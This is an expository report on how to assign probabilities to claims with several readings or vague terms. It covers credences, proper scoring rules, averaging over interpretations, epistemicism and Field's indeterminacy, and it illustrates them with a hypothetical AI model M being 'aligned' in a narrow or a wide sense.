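# Assigning probabilities to claims that can be read in several ways

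## What a probability is attached to when a sentence has several readings

People often state how sure they are of a claim as a probability from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), or as a percentage. Such numbers appear in forecasting tournaments, expert surveys and public arguments about technology. They work well for a claim like "the coin will land heads", but less well for a claim with several readings, some true and some false, because even a sincere person's number may not show what they were sure of.

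Suppose Ana and Ben, who have each met Ruth once, both call the sentence "Ruth has a child" 65% likely. Ana means a son or daughter of any age, while Ben means one who has not yet grown up. Their opinions may differ even though their numbers match. Anyone with a young child also has a child in Ana's sense, so Ben must give Ana's version at least 65%. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that Ruth has only grown-up children, he must give it 75%. If Ruth's only child turns out to be a forty-year-old daughter, Ana's claim was true and Ben's was false.

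### Credences, claims and readings

Philosophers call a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1, a credence. Betting can make the number concrete. On the simplest version of this idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person with a credence of 0.65 in something should find $65 an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if it is true. The link is loose, since someone who hates gambling may refuse the ticket at any price. But it shows that Ruth's case lacks a clear rule for when the seller has to pay. If Ruth's only daughter is forty, Ana expects $100 and Ben expects nothing.

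In this report, a claim is the sentence that people hear, before anyone has settled what it means. A reading is one definite thing the claim could mean, true or false in each possible situation. A reading is what philosophers call a proposition, which Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, describes as an abstract entity that a declarative sentence can express and that can have a truth-value.

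Probability theory assigns probabilities to the readings of a sentence, because it defines them over possibilities. It starts from a list of possibilities, exactly one of which holds. For Ruth there are three: she has a young child, she has only grown-up children, or she has no children. A person's credences in the three must add up to 1, and Ben's might be 0.65, 0.10 and 0.25. A proposition is the set of possibilities in which it is true, and its credence is the sum of their credences. "Ruth has a child" in Ana's sense covers the first two possibilities, so Ben's credence in it is 0.75. In Ben's own sense it covers only the first, so his credence is 0.65. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains that in a formal language, a separate function has to map each sentence to a set of possibilities before the sentence means anything. English speakers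 share no such function for "child", so the words "Ruth has a child" don't by themselves determine which set is meant.

The same point holds for the best-known test of whether credences fit together. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation will pay $75 for a $100 ticket on the first and $30 for a $100 ticket on the second. Exactly one ticket pays, so the buyer spends $105 to receive $100 and loses $5 whatever happens. Now suppose the tickets read "Ruth has a child" and "Ruth does not have a child", but "child" means a child of any age on the first ticket and a young child on the second. If Ruth has only grown-up children, both tickets pay, so the buyer no longer faces a sure loss and the same two credences are consistent. We therefore have to know which readings a person's credences belong to before we can tell whether they contradict each other.

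In *Probability Theory*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes imagined a robot that reasons by fixed rules. He required every proposition given to it to have an unambiguous meaning and to be either true or false, even if no one could find out which. Jaynes believed both that Beethoven and Berlioz never met and that Beethoven's music has a better sustained quality than Berlioz's, but he allowed the first and excluded the second, at least initially.

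Some philosophers hold that the objects of belief are sentences, or something else finer than sets of possibilities, usually because people can fail to notice that two sentences have the same content. Mahtani (2024), in *The Objects of Credence*, argues that credences are "opaque" in this way. For example, someone who has never heard that George Orwell was Eric Blair may be confident that Orwell was a writer and doubt that Blair was. Ana and Ben have the opposite problem, since their one sentence has two possible contents. Treating sentences as the objects of belief would not solve it, because a sentence whose meaning is left open still doesn't settle when the seller of the ticket has to pay.

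### Ambiguity, vagueness, missing detail and ignorance

A person may hesitate over a claim for several reasons, only some of which concern its wording. To sort these cases, it helps to ask whether more facts about the world would settle the matter, and whether asking the speaker what they meant would settle it.

| Source of the hesitation | Example | More facts? | Asking the speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
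| Ignorance | "Beethoven and Berlioz never met" | Yes | No |
| Ambiguity | "Ruth has a child" | No, until someone picks a reading | Yes, as to which reading |
| Missing detail | "The kitchen will be finished" | No, until someone adds a date | Yes, as to the date |
| Vagueness | "He is tall", of a man of 180 cm | No | No |

Ignorance of the facts is the ordinary case, and people invented probabilities to handle it. The lives of Beethoven and Berlioz overlapped by 24 years, but Jaynes doubted that they met because Berlioz's memoirs neither mention a meeting nor deny one. Nobody is likely to establish the truth now. The test is whether the facts would settle the question if we had them, and here a single reliable letter describing a meeting would be enough.

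Ambiguity means having two or more distinct readings. Ana and Ben could learn everything about Ruth's children from a complete family record and still not know which of them had used the sentence in the intended way. The speaker could tell them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a speaker can resolve an ambiguity without departing from literal usage, for instance by declaring that "child" meant an immature offspring. Linguists can also test for ambiguity without a speaker, by checking whether a sentence that both applies and denies the same word can make sense. "That bank isn't a bank", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), is awkward but makes sense if said of a riverside. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" doesn't make sense, because "aunt" has a single meaning that covers both a mother's sisters and a father's.

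The aunt example is a case of missing detail. If a man with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto says he will visit "one of my sisters", his claim has a single clear meaning and is true if he visits any of them. A listener can give it a credence as it stands. Problems arise when listeners fill in missing details without saying so. Read literally, "the kitchen will be finished" is true if the builders finish it in any year, and deserves a probability close to 1, but a listener who assumes "by Christmas" may say 0.3. Titelbaum's example of a sentence that expresses a proposition, "Nuclear fusion is a viable energy source", can be filled in differently too, since one reader will think of this decade and another of this century, and they may differ over whose standard of viability counts. Once people complete a claim in different ways, it has several readings in practice, and their probabilities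 are no more comparable than Ana's and Ben's. This is easier to fix, though, because whoever made the claim can add a date or name a judge.

Neither question resolves vagueness. A vague word has no sharp boundary, and a borderline case is one to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man of 180 cm, for whom there is no absolute answer to whether he should be called tall. His height is already known, so measuring him again does not help. Nor does asking the speaker, because a speaker cannot make "tall" literally mean "over 181 cm" just by intending it. In 1902, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attributed vagueness to the fact that "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". Some apparent borderline cases can be settled by inquiry. For example, a mother who cannot tell by looking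 whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. A case is borderline in the strict sense only if it remains open after every possible test.

A single word can cause more than one of these problems. If Ben explains that he meant a young child, that removes the ambiguity, but a seventeen-year-old daughter may still be a borderline case.

Sources draw the line between ambiguity and vagueness in different places. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity because one vague expression corresponds to many more precise ones, as "tall" does to "over 178 cm", "over 181 cm" and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on ambiguity acknowledges such theories but describes a difference. Both meanings of "bank" are definitely meanings of the word, while "over 181 cm" is only an acceptable way to make "tall" more precise.

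Distinguishing ambiguity from vagueness is useful in practice because they should affect credences differently. Someone sure that all bachelors are men has no reason to become less sure on learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal. But someone who believes a ferry is seaworthy and then learns that it is a borderline case of "seaworthy" should become less confident, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

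### The example claim

One small example will serve for comparing the rules that people have proposed. The claim is "Model M is aligned", where M is an imaginary AI model and "aligned" is the word AI researchers use, in several senses, for a system that behaves as people want it to. Let it have exactly two readings:

- **Narrow:** M does what its operators ask in the situations in which its developers tested it.
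- **Wide:** M does what its operators ask in those situations and in untested ones as well.

For simplicity, we assume that neither reading is vague. The wide reading entails the narrow one, because if M behaves well everywhere, it behaves well where its developers tested it. The wide reading therefore cannot be true while the narrow one is false, and an imaginary, well-informed person spreads her credence over the other three combinations of true and false.

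| Possibility | Narrow reading | Wide reading | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| M does as asked everywhere | True | True | 0.4 |
| M does as asked in tested situations only | True | False | 0.5 |
| M fails even in tested situations | False | False | 0.1 |

Adding up the rows gives her a credence of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 in the narrow reading and 0.4 in the wide one. The three invented numbers reflect her uncertainty about M, not about the word "aligned", so asking whoever wrote the claim what it meant would change none of them, but facts about M would. Suppose an audit of the test records proves that M did everything its operators asked in the tested situations. The last row drops to zero, and the usual rule for learning from evidence divides the other two by 0.9 so that they again sum to 1. The sentence is now certain on the narrow reading, but its probability on the wide reading rises only to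 about 0.44, which is still less than even odds.

More facts could not close that gap. If she learned for certain that the middle row holds, she would know everything about M that bears on either reading, but she would still have no obvious answer to "How likely is it that M is aligned?"

Readings related in this way are also easy to overlook. "Dog" can mean any member of the species or only a male, and linguists find such pairs hard to test for because the meanings overlap so much. "M is aligned, but M isn't aligned" makes sense if the first "aligned" is narrow and the second wide. In the reverse order, it is a contradiction, and a hearer who tries that order first may conclude that the word has only one meaning. Two people can discuss M for some time before noticing that one of them has said nothing about untested situations.

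### Scoring a forecast

Asking for a number is of little use if people gain by misstating it. Weather forecasters met this problem early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing ways of grading forecasts tempted the forecaster into "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed a grade that removed the temptation. Statisticians now call such a grade a proper scoring rule: a way of scoring forecasts under which stating one's true credence gives the best expected score. For a yes-or-no question, the common form of Brier's score, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give it, is

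(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. (Brier's original adds the penalties for "rain" and "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2.) The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score; another, Metaculus, uses a different proper rule based on logarithms.

The person in the example has a credence of 0.4 in the wide reading. If the question is explicitly about that reading, honesty costs her, on average,

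0.4 × (0.4 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.4 − 0)² = 0.144 + 0.096 = 0.24.

Announcing 0.9 instead would give her an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49. In general, someone with credence q who announces p has an expected penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Squaring matters because if the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, her expected penalty would be 0.4 + 0.2p, and she would do best to announce 0, even though her credence is 0.4.

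All of this assumes a value for y. Suppose M does as asked in the tested situations and nowhere else. On the narrow reading y is 1, and her forecast of 0.4 gets a penalty of 0.36; on the wide reading y is 0, and the penalty is 0.16. Forecasting sites deal with this by publishing criteria and making an official decision under them, called the resolution. Occasionally they annul a question instead, closing it without scoring anyone. For a conceptual thesis, a claim whose truth depends largely on definitions and reasoning, no single future event will supply a value for y. A proper scoring rule gives her a reason to say 0.9 about the narrow reading and 0.4 about the wide one. People disagree about which single number she should give for the bare sentence "Model M is aligned".

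## Averaging over the possible readings

The simplest way to get a single number for "Model M is aligned" is to treat the meaning of the sentence as another unknown. The person in the example does not know how M behaves outside its tests, and she may not know which reading is right. She can assign probabilities to both unknowns, then add up the probabilities of the cases in which the sentence is true.

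### The rule

The weight of a reading is the probability that it is the right one. Depending on the purpose, the right reading may be the one the speaker had in mind or the one a judge will use. The rule takes, for each reading, the probability that it is both right and true, and adds these up. If the weights have nothing to do with how M behaves, each term is the weight multiplied by the credence in that reading. With equal weights, the example gives

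0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.

Because the wide reading entails the narrow one, a shorter calculation gives the same figure. The credence that M does as asked everywhere is 0.4, and in that case the sentence is true on either reading. The credence that M does as asked only in tested situations is 0.5, and in that case the sentence is true only on the narrow reading. If w is the weight on the narrow reading, the probability that the sentence is true is 0.4 + 0.5w. This ranges from 0.4 to 0.9, rising by five percentage points for every ten points of weight added to the narrow reading.

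The forum post *Evaluating the truth of statements in a world of ambiguous language* explains the rule with a sentence that could belong to two languages, about a man who is under water and moving downwards. In English the sentence means that he is sinking, and in broken German it means that he is deep in thought. The probability that the sentence is true is the chance that it is English times the chance that he is sinking, plus the chance that it is German times the chance that he is deep in thought.

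The weights on the readings change with evidence, as other credences do. "The store is 500 metres away" could mean 500 metres to the nearest metre or something much looser, and the post notes that the strict reading gains weight if the speaker is holding a laser rangefinder. Likewise, "M is aligned" probably has the narrow reading in a developer's table of test results and the wide one in an advertisement.

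### Meanings that vary from world to world

*A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (Bjorndahl, 2025) makes this idea precise. It treats a sentence's meaning as a set of possibilities, or "worlds", and lets that set differ from world to world, so that uncertainty about meaning becomes part of the uncertainty about which world is actual. If p(x) is the meaning of sentence p at world x, then p is true at x when p(x) includes x. The worlds where p is true form its truth set, and a person's credence in p is the probability of that set.

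In Bjorndahl's example, a friend has flipped a fair coin, can see how it landed, and reports "Heads". You think there is a 60% chance that the friend reports accurately, a 20% chance that they are bored and say "Heads" however the coin landed, and a 20% chance that they are bored and say "Tails" however it landed.

| The friend | Coin landed heads | Coin landed tails | What "Heads" tells you |
|---|---|---|---|
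| Reports accurately | 0.3 | 0.3 | The coin landed heads |
| Always says "Heads" | 0.1 | 0.1 | Nothing about the coin |
| Always says "Tails" | 0.1 | 0.1 | Impossible, since this friend never says it |

If your friend is accurate, "Heads" is true only if the coin landed heads. If your friend always says "Heads", the report excludes nothing about the coin, so it counts as true however the coin landed. If your friend always says "Tails", the meaning of "Heads" is the empty set, so it is true in neither case. The truth set therefore contains three of the six worlds, with a total probability of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5. When you hear the report, you discard the other worlds and divide by 0.5. The remaining worlds where the coin landed heads have a total probability of 0.4, so your credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 0.4/0.5 = 4/5.

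As Bjorndahl points out, the last step didn't need the variable meanings, because the three worlds in which the friend says "Heads" can be listed without them. The meanings are needed to calculate the probability that the report, as the friend means it, guarantees heads. Only an accurate friend's report does, so this probability is 0.3/0.5 = 3/5. It is 1/5 lower than the ordinary credence because it leaves out the case where the friend always says "Heads" and happens to be right. Bjorndahl calls this lower figure evidentially supported belief, and it is an instance of what statisticians call a belief function. It can be far below the ordinary credence. For example, someone who is certain that the friend is accurate remains certain after the report, but the evidential support for that belief is 0, because "Heads" never guarantees that the person saying it is accurate.

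Bjorndahl also mentions a rule closer to plain averaging but sets it aside. You work out what you would believe after learning each possible meaning, then average the results using the weights the meanings had before the friend spoke. Bjorndahl says only that this brings "a host of interpretational difficulties". In the coin example, one difficulty is that the old weights still give 20% to the friend who always says "Tails", even though hearing "Heads" has ruled that friend out. The average would then have to include what you would believe after learning something impossible, which nobody can say.

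### When the meaning depends on the facts

Multiplying a weight by a credence is correct only if the two are independent, and often they are not. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, the philosopher Williamson separates two reasons why "Jack is bald" might be true in one case and false in another. Jack may have less hair in the first, or people may use "bald" a little differently. Williamson begins by treating these reasons as independent, but he expects this assumption to fail in more complex cases, partly because our descriptions are part of the world they describe.

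Judges may hear about M before they rule, so their choice of reading may depend on what M did. Suppose they adopt the narrow reading half the time if M does as asked everywhere or if it fails even in tested situations. But if M passed its tests and then failed elsewhere, judges have those failures in mind and adopt the narrow reading only 20% of the time. Splitting each of the example's three rows by reading gives six worlds.

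| How M behaves | Judge adopts the narrow reading | Judge adopts the wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| As asked everywhere | 0.20 (yes) | 0.20 (yes) |
| As asked in tested situations only | 0.10 (yes) | 0.40 (no) |
| Fails even in tested situations | 0.05 (no) | 0.05 (no) |

The chance that the judge says "yes" is the sum of the three "yes" cells, 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Multiplying the column totals, 0.35 and 0.65, by the credences in the two readings gives 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.575, which is too high. The narrow reading has an average weight of 0.35 but a weight of only 0.2 in the middle row, the one row where the choice of reading changes the ruling. To get the right answer from the column totals, we would have to multiply each by the probability that the reading is true *given that the judge adopts it*, which is 0.30/0.35, or about 0.86, for the narrow reading and 0.20/0.65, or about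 0.31, for the wide one.

The dependence can also raise the probability of a "yes". A charitable judge who adopts whichever reading makes the claim true would say "yes" with probability 0.9. The error can be even larger when the readings exclude each other. If exactly one of two readings is true, each with probability 0.5, a charitable judge will certainly say "yes", but multiplying gives 0.5.

### Where the rule fits

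The rule works best when something will settle the reading, and a judge's ruling is the clearest case. In the simple version, the weights are equal and independent of M's behaviour. If a forecasting site will score her by the Brier rule on what the judge decides, she should announce 0.65, which has an expected penalty of 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. Announcing 0.9 or 0.4, her credences in the claim under the two readings, would raise the expected penalty to 0.29. Her forecast is now partly about the judge, which is appropriate because the judge's decision determines her score.

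The other good case for averaging is interpreting what someone has told us. Suppose an engineer who knows everything about M's behaviour says, sincerely, that M is aligned, and a listener thinks the engineer equally likely to mean either reading. As with the coin, the listener keeps only the worlds in which the sentence is true as the engineer means it, and these have a total probability of 0.65. The probability that M does as asked everywhere rises from 0.4 to 0.4/0.65, or about 0.62. The listener should also raise the probability that the engineer meant the narrow reading, from 0.5 to 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69, because an honest engineer is more likely to be able to call M aligned in that sense.

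The rule does not describe people who have never noticed that a sentence is ambiguous. Halpern and Kets (2014), in *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity*, model such people by giving each person just one interpretation of a sentence. In one version of their logic, no one considers that others might interpret the sentence differently. They also describe a politician who knows that different groups of voters will interpret the same statement differently, and that each group will notice only its own interpretation.

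Halpern and Kets (2012), in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*, apply the idea to a theorem of the economist Robert Aumann. Aumann showed that people who start from the same probabilities cannot "agree to disagree": if their current probabilities for something are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Halpern and Kets show that this result fails when language is ambiguous. Two people could share all three credences in the example, yet one could say M is 90% likely to be aligned and the other 40%. Each might think the other knows something more about M, when they only interpret a word differently. Once they noticed that the word has two readings, they could average over them, and giving the readings equal weight would bring them both to 0.65.

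### Ngo's objection

Averaging over the readings assumes that there is a fact about which one is right. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that ordinary claims do not fit this picture. A Bayesian, in Ngo's sense, assigns credences to propositions that are either true or false, but Ngo thinks that many claims are true to a degree. "Large" applies more or less well depending on a thing's size, and "there's a grocery store 500 meters away" may be true as an approximation but false if taken exactly. Ngo does not recommend any existing logic of degrees, and admits to not knowing what it would mean for a claim to be some exact percentage true. Ngo's larger aim is for people to reason with whole models of the world, which can be closer to or further from the truth, instead of with separate propositions.

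Several commenters thought that assigning probabilities to a sentence's possible meanings would serve the same purpose as giving it a degree of truth. One argued that the examples are single sentences with several interpretations, and that a degree of truth leaves out how context selects among them, which is the interesting part. If someone says "500 metres" and the distance is 503, the error is three metres, and converting that into a degree of truth loses information. Another asked why anyone would reason about an ambiguous statement when they could ask the speaker to be more precise and reason about the answer instead. According to the post with the sinking man, which is itself a reply to Ngo, every such statement is strictly true or strictly false, with a probability for each.

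The two approaches can often produce the same numbers. A commenter on that reply suggested supposing that a claim counts as true when its degree of truth passes some unknown threshold, then assigning probabilities to the possible values of that threshold. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a claim that is true to degree 0.7 has a 70% chance of counting as true.

Ngo's example of the Earth is harder to translate. "The Earth is a sphere" seems mostly true, and by definition every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre. Together these imply that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, which is absurd because it would rule out mountains. If "mostly true" became a credence of 0.85 and the definition were certain, the absurd conclusion would also get a credence of at least 0.85. A defender of averaging can answer that the premises are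 not true on the same reading. The Earth is a sphere in a loose sense, but points on the surface of a loose sphere are only roughly equally far from its centre. This answer works, but it means that anyone combining two averaged credences must first check that the words have the same reading in both claims.

Ngo's strongest case involves a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. The friend may never have considered whether this would include people genetically engineering their descendants into a different species, uploading their minds, or all having themselves frozen for later revival. If so, Ngo sees no fact about whether the claim covered these outcomes. Asking the friend might not help, because the answer could depend on how one raised each possibility. A commenter replied that a Bayesian can still treat the meaning as an uncertain variable, even one that stays uncertain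 after we learn the complete physical state of the world. The commenter compared it to the temperature of a gas, which in the standard statistical model remains very slightly uncertain even to someone who knows the speed of every particle.

That reply preserves the arithmetic but gives up part of what made credences useful. If one person sold another a ticket that pays $100 if the friend's sentence is true, they would have nothing to check, even at the end of the century. They could appoint someone to decide, and the weights would then be predictions about that person's decision. This is a sensible use of the rule, but the result is no longer the probability that what the friend said was true.

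### Epistemicism

A commenter on the sinking-man post illustrated the difficulty with a speaker who says the store is 500 metres away. The speaker will admit to being wrong if the distance turns out to be 10 metres and claim to be right if it is 500.001 metres. For some distances in between, the speaker has no view about whether the claim covered them. The commenter asked what the uncertainty would be about if we modelled this as uncertainty, and how anyone would check.

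Epistemicism, the theory of vagueness that Williamson defends, has the most direct answer. It holds that every vague word has an exact boundary, but that we cannot know which side a borderline case falls on. As MacFarlane (2020) notes in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, this implies that adding a particular kernel of corn makes a heap, and that one's youth has a last second. Epistemicists think people reject this because they assume they would know about any boundary their own words had. But there are plenty of facts people don't know, such as the current air pressure.

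Williamson also explains why we cannot find the boundary. If people had used "bald" slightly differently, its boundary would have been slightly different, and no speaker could have told the difference. Someone who correctly calls Jack, a borderline case, bald could therefore easily have said something false in the same words, and a belief that could so easily have been wrong isn't knowledge. If Williamson is right, the averaging rule applies to vague words unchanged. The weights are credences about where the boundary lies, a question that has a right answer even if nobody can discover it.

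Epistemicists have trouble explaining what puts the boundary in one place and not another. People can understand "at least as tall as the Empire State Building" without knowing its height in metres, because the building itself fixes the line. Nothing comparable fixes the line for "tall". They reply that the way people use the word fixes it somehow, and that we should not expect to see how. MacFarlane reports that critics have found this hard to accept.

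In MacFarlane's example, a chemist with a row of test tubes between 10 and 25 cm in height tells an assistant, "Some of the tall test tubes contain hydrofluoric acid." This rules out the possibility that only the 22 cm tubes contain acid if "tall" starts at 24 cm, but not if it starts at 21 cm. The assistant cannot tell which cutoff she has in mind, but seems to understand her anyway. An assistant who follows the averaging rule would spread weight over the cutoffs. If she has no cutoff in mind, none of them is the right one to give a weight of 1 unless the general use of "tall" fixes a boundary.

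Other philosophers deny that any reading of a vague sentence is the right one. Braun and Sider, in *Vague, So Untrue*, hold that vagueness is a lot like ambiguity, that a sentence needs a unique meaning to be true or false, and that nothing gives "red" a unique meaning. On this view, every term in the sum is zero, so the rule gives every vague claim a probability of 0, including the claim that an object is red, however red it is.

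Even if epistemicism is true, it doesn't help much with "Model M is aligned". Williamson's explanation depends on differences in meaning too small for speakers to notice, but anyone can tell the narrow reading from the wide one once someone has pointed them out. For this claim, which reading is right has to depend on whoever made the claim or whoever will judge it. If the writer never thought about untested situations and nobody is going to judge the claim, no fact makes either reading right, so the weights aren't probabilities of anything.

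### What the single number hides

Even where the weights make sense, the average mixes uncertainty about what the claim means with uncertainty about whether it is true, and the result doesn't show how much of each there is. Three people might all say 0.65 about M but respond very differently to news. The first is the person in the example, who gives the two readings equal weight. The second is sure that the claim has the wide reading and thinks it 65% likely to be true. The third is sure that M does as asked only in tested situations, and thinks it 65% likely that the claim has the narrow reading.

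| Person | Probability now | After learning that M does not do as asked everywhere | After learning that the claim has the wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure about both M and the wording | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Unsure only about M | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Unsure only about the wording | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

A clearer question would settle the matter for the third person, but further testing of M could never change their mind. The second person could be swayed by further testing but not by a clearer question. Someone who saw only the three identical answers would not know whether to pay for more tests or rewrite the question.

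The average can also mislead people who act on it. A company that wants to use M only for tasks its developers have already tested needs the probability of the narrow reading, 0.9, while one that plans to use M for new tasks needs the probability of the wide reading, 0.4. If both rely on 0.65, the first will be too cautious and the second too confident.

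## Credence when no reading is the right one

Averaging over readings assumes there is a fact about which reading is right, and for some sentences there may be no such fact. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, takes an example from the history of physics. Since Newton, physicists have distinguished an object's mass from its weight, the force with which gravity pulls on it. Earlier speakers made no such distinction when they called one thing "heavier than" another. They were nearly always comparing things on the Earth's surface, where more mass almost always means more weight, so their use of the words fitted both relations about equally well. But a boulder on the Moon can have more mass and less weight than a boulder on Earth, and there may be no fact about whether it is "heavier" in the sense those speakers gave the word.

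Field thinks there is no answer to whether "heavier than" stood for having more mass or having more weight before Newton. If it had stood for neither, nobody before Newton would have said anything true by calling an anvil heavier than a feather, and no third relation better fits how people used the term. So Field concludes that it "sort of stood for" both. A thing with more mass and more weight than another was determinately heavier in the old sense, but if it had only more mass or only more weight, there was no fact of the matter. We could ask someone who says "Ruth has a child" which reading they meant, but asking would not have helped here, because speakers before Newton did not distinguish mass from weight.

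Newton's vocabulary had the same defect. Einstein in effect discovered that "more massive" could mean having more rest mass or more momentum per unit of velocity. Field infers that some of our present terms may also be indeterminate in ways nobody can yet notice.

An epistemicist would reply that the old word did stand for one of the two relations and that we can't find out which. Field finds this "beyond belief", because it erases a distinction physicists rely on, between a fact no one can discover and the absence of any fact. Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no measurement could show whether two distant events were simultaneous in an absolute sense, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact about it. Questions about the inside of a black hole may have answers that no one can reach, but Field does not believe that the question about the boulder has an answer of that kind.

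"Model M is aligned" is like the boulder example if its writer never thought about untested situations and nobody will ever judge it. Philosophers have proposed several ways to assign credences in such a case. They mostly agree when M does as asked everywhere or fails even in tested situations, because both readings then have the same truth value. They differ over the split case, in which M does as asked only in tested situations. The person in the example gives the split case a probability of 0.5.

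### Truth on every reading

The usual starting point is supervaluationism. On this theory, as stated in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (Keefe, 2016), a sentence is true if it is true on every way of making its words precise, false if it is false on every such way, and otherwise neither. Similarly, a claim with several readings is determinately true if it is true on every reading that the use of its words allows, and determinately false if it is false on every such reading. "M is aligned" is determinately true if M does as asked everywhere and determinately false if M fails even in tested situations. In the split case, where M does as asked in tested situations but not everywhere, the claim is neither.

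Some compound sentences are still true in the split case. "M is aligned or M is not aligned" is true on the narrow reading because its first half is true, and on the wide reading because its second half is true. It is therefore determinately true, although neither half is. Keefe's example is a patch of colour on the border between red and orange. People readily agree that it is red or orange, even if they will not commit to either colour.

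Separating truth from determinate truth also blocks an argument, which Field credits to Williamson, that every question has a determinate answer. The argument is that M is either aligned or not, and whichever is true is determinately true, so there is a determinate fact about whether M is aligned. Someone who accepts the distinction can grant the first premise, which is ordinary logic, and reject the second.

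Field wants to keep that logic but thinks that supervaluationism's explanation of "determinately" is circular. The explanation relies on a list of the readings that the use of the words allows. If the list includes only the correct reading, nothing is ever indeterminate. It must therefore include every reading that is not determinately incorrect, but that condition uses the word being explained. Field instead describes how a person's credences behave when she suspects that a question has no determinate answer.

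### Believing only what is determinately true

Write D for "it is determinate that". Field starts with an ordinary probability function P, which covers claims containing D as well as others, and defines a person's credence Q in any claim A by

Q(A) = P(DA).

On Field's view, a person's degree of belief in a claim, Q, equals the probability, P, that the claim is determinately true. Field treats P as a fictitious function used only to generate Q, and takes Q to be what the person really believes.

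In the example, "M is aligned" is determinately true only if M does as asked everywhere, so her credence in it is 0.4. Its negation is determinately true only if M fails even in tested situations, so her credence in that is 0.1. The two add up to only 0.5 because neither is determinately true in the split case, which has the remaining probability of 0.5. Field therefore gives up the law that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. He keeps the laws of logic, and she still gives "M is aligned or M is not aligned" a credence of 1 because it is determinately true in all three cases.

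If she learns for certain that M is a split case, her credences in "M is aligned" and "M is not aligned" both fall to 0, while her credence that one or the other holds stays at 1. This separates two states of mind that ordinary probabilities treat alike. Dietz, in *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth*, compares "the coin will land heads" with "the coin is green". Someone might give both claims a probability of 0.5 but think only the second is likely to lack a determinate answer. Under Field's rule, the first claim and its negation would keep 0.5 each, while the second claim and its negation would get less than 0.5 each.

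Under this rule, her credence that M is *determinately* aligned is 0.4, the same as her credence that M is aligned, which looks odd because the first claim is stronger. Field replies that her credences in the negations differ. She gives 0.1 to "M is not aligned" but 0.6 to "M is not determinately aligned", because the latter is also true in the split case.

Field's credences are a kind of belief function, a tool that Glenn Shafer developed for reasons unrelated to vagueness. Ordinary probability divides a total of 1 among single possibilities. As Dietz explains, Shafer divides it among *sets* of possibilities, and the share given to a set measures belief that commits a person to that set but to nothing narrower. A person's credence in a proposition is the sum of the shares of all the sets inside it. If there are two possibilities and she gives a third to each one alone and a third to the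 pair, her credence in each is 1/3, and her credence that one or the other holds is 1.

For M, take "aligned" and "not aligned" as the two possibilities. She puts 0.4 on the first alone, 0.1 on the second alone and 0.5 on the pair. In Shafer's system, the credence in "A or B" must be at least

Q(A) + Q(B) − Q(A and B),

while in ordinary probability it must equal this amount. With "not A" in place of B, the sum is 0.4 + 0.1 − 0 = 0.5, and her credence of 1 in "A or not A" is comfortably above it. Bjorndahl's "evidentially supported belief" in the coin example came from the same mathematics. There the share on the pair came from a friend whose report might say nothing about the coin, and here it comes from a word that doesn't settle the split case.

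Field adds one rule to Shafer's: the credence that A is determinately true or B is determinately true must exactly equal the sum above. Her credence that "M is aligned" has a determinate answer is therefore 0.5.

Field's account is meant to explain why it is misguided even to speculate about a question one takes to be indeterminate. Suppose we know Joe's income, assets and debts, and he is a borderline case of "rich". By ordinary logic he either is rich or isn't, yet wondering which seems pointless. Field's explanation is that a sensible person doesn't divide a credence of 1 between the two answers, so she has no leaning to refine. Field also applies this to the size of the set of real numbers, which the usual axioms of set theory leave open. A mathematician whose credences in an answer and its negation add up to 1 may look for evidence for one side. Another, whose credences add up to less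 because she thinks the concept of a set leaves the matter open, will regard talk of evidence as misguided and develop each possibility for its own sake.

The example claim is a mixed case. Further tests of M are worth running because they might show that M does as asked everywhere or that it fails outright. Only someone who already knew that M was a split case would have nothing left to investigate.

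Dietz mainly objects that nobody has said what Field's numbers measure. If they are prices for bets, they lead to a sure loss. Someone who sells a $100 ticket on "M is aligned" for $40 and another on "M is not aligned" for $10 collects $50 but owes $100 if one of the tickets must pay. Field replies that bets on an indeterminate question have no right outcome, so the betting argument doesn't apply to them. Dietz answers that this removes a reason for using ordinary probabilities but gives no reason for using Field's. Field's reply would also exempt bets about the inside of a black hole, which no one can settle, yet he wants ordinary credences there. To distinguish the two cases, Field would need an account of indeterminacy that doesn't rest on credences.

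We can give the numbers a meaning by having each ticket pay only if its claim is true on both readings. In the split case neither ticket pays, so the seller keeps the $50, and $40 and $10 are fair prices. But 0.4 is then the ordinary probability of a different claim, "M is aligned on both readings", which we could have asked about directly.

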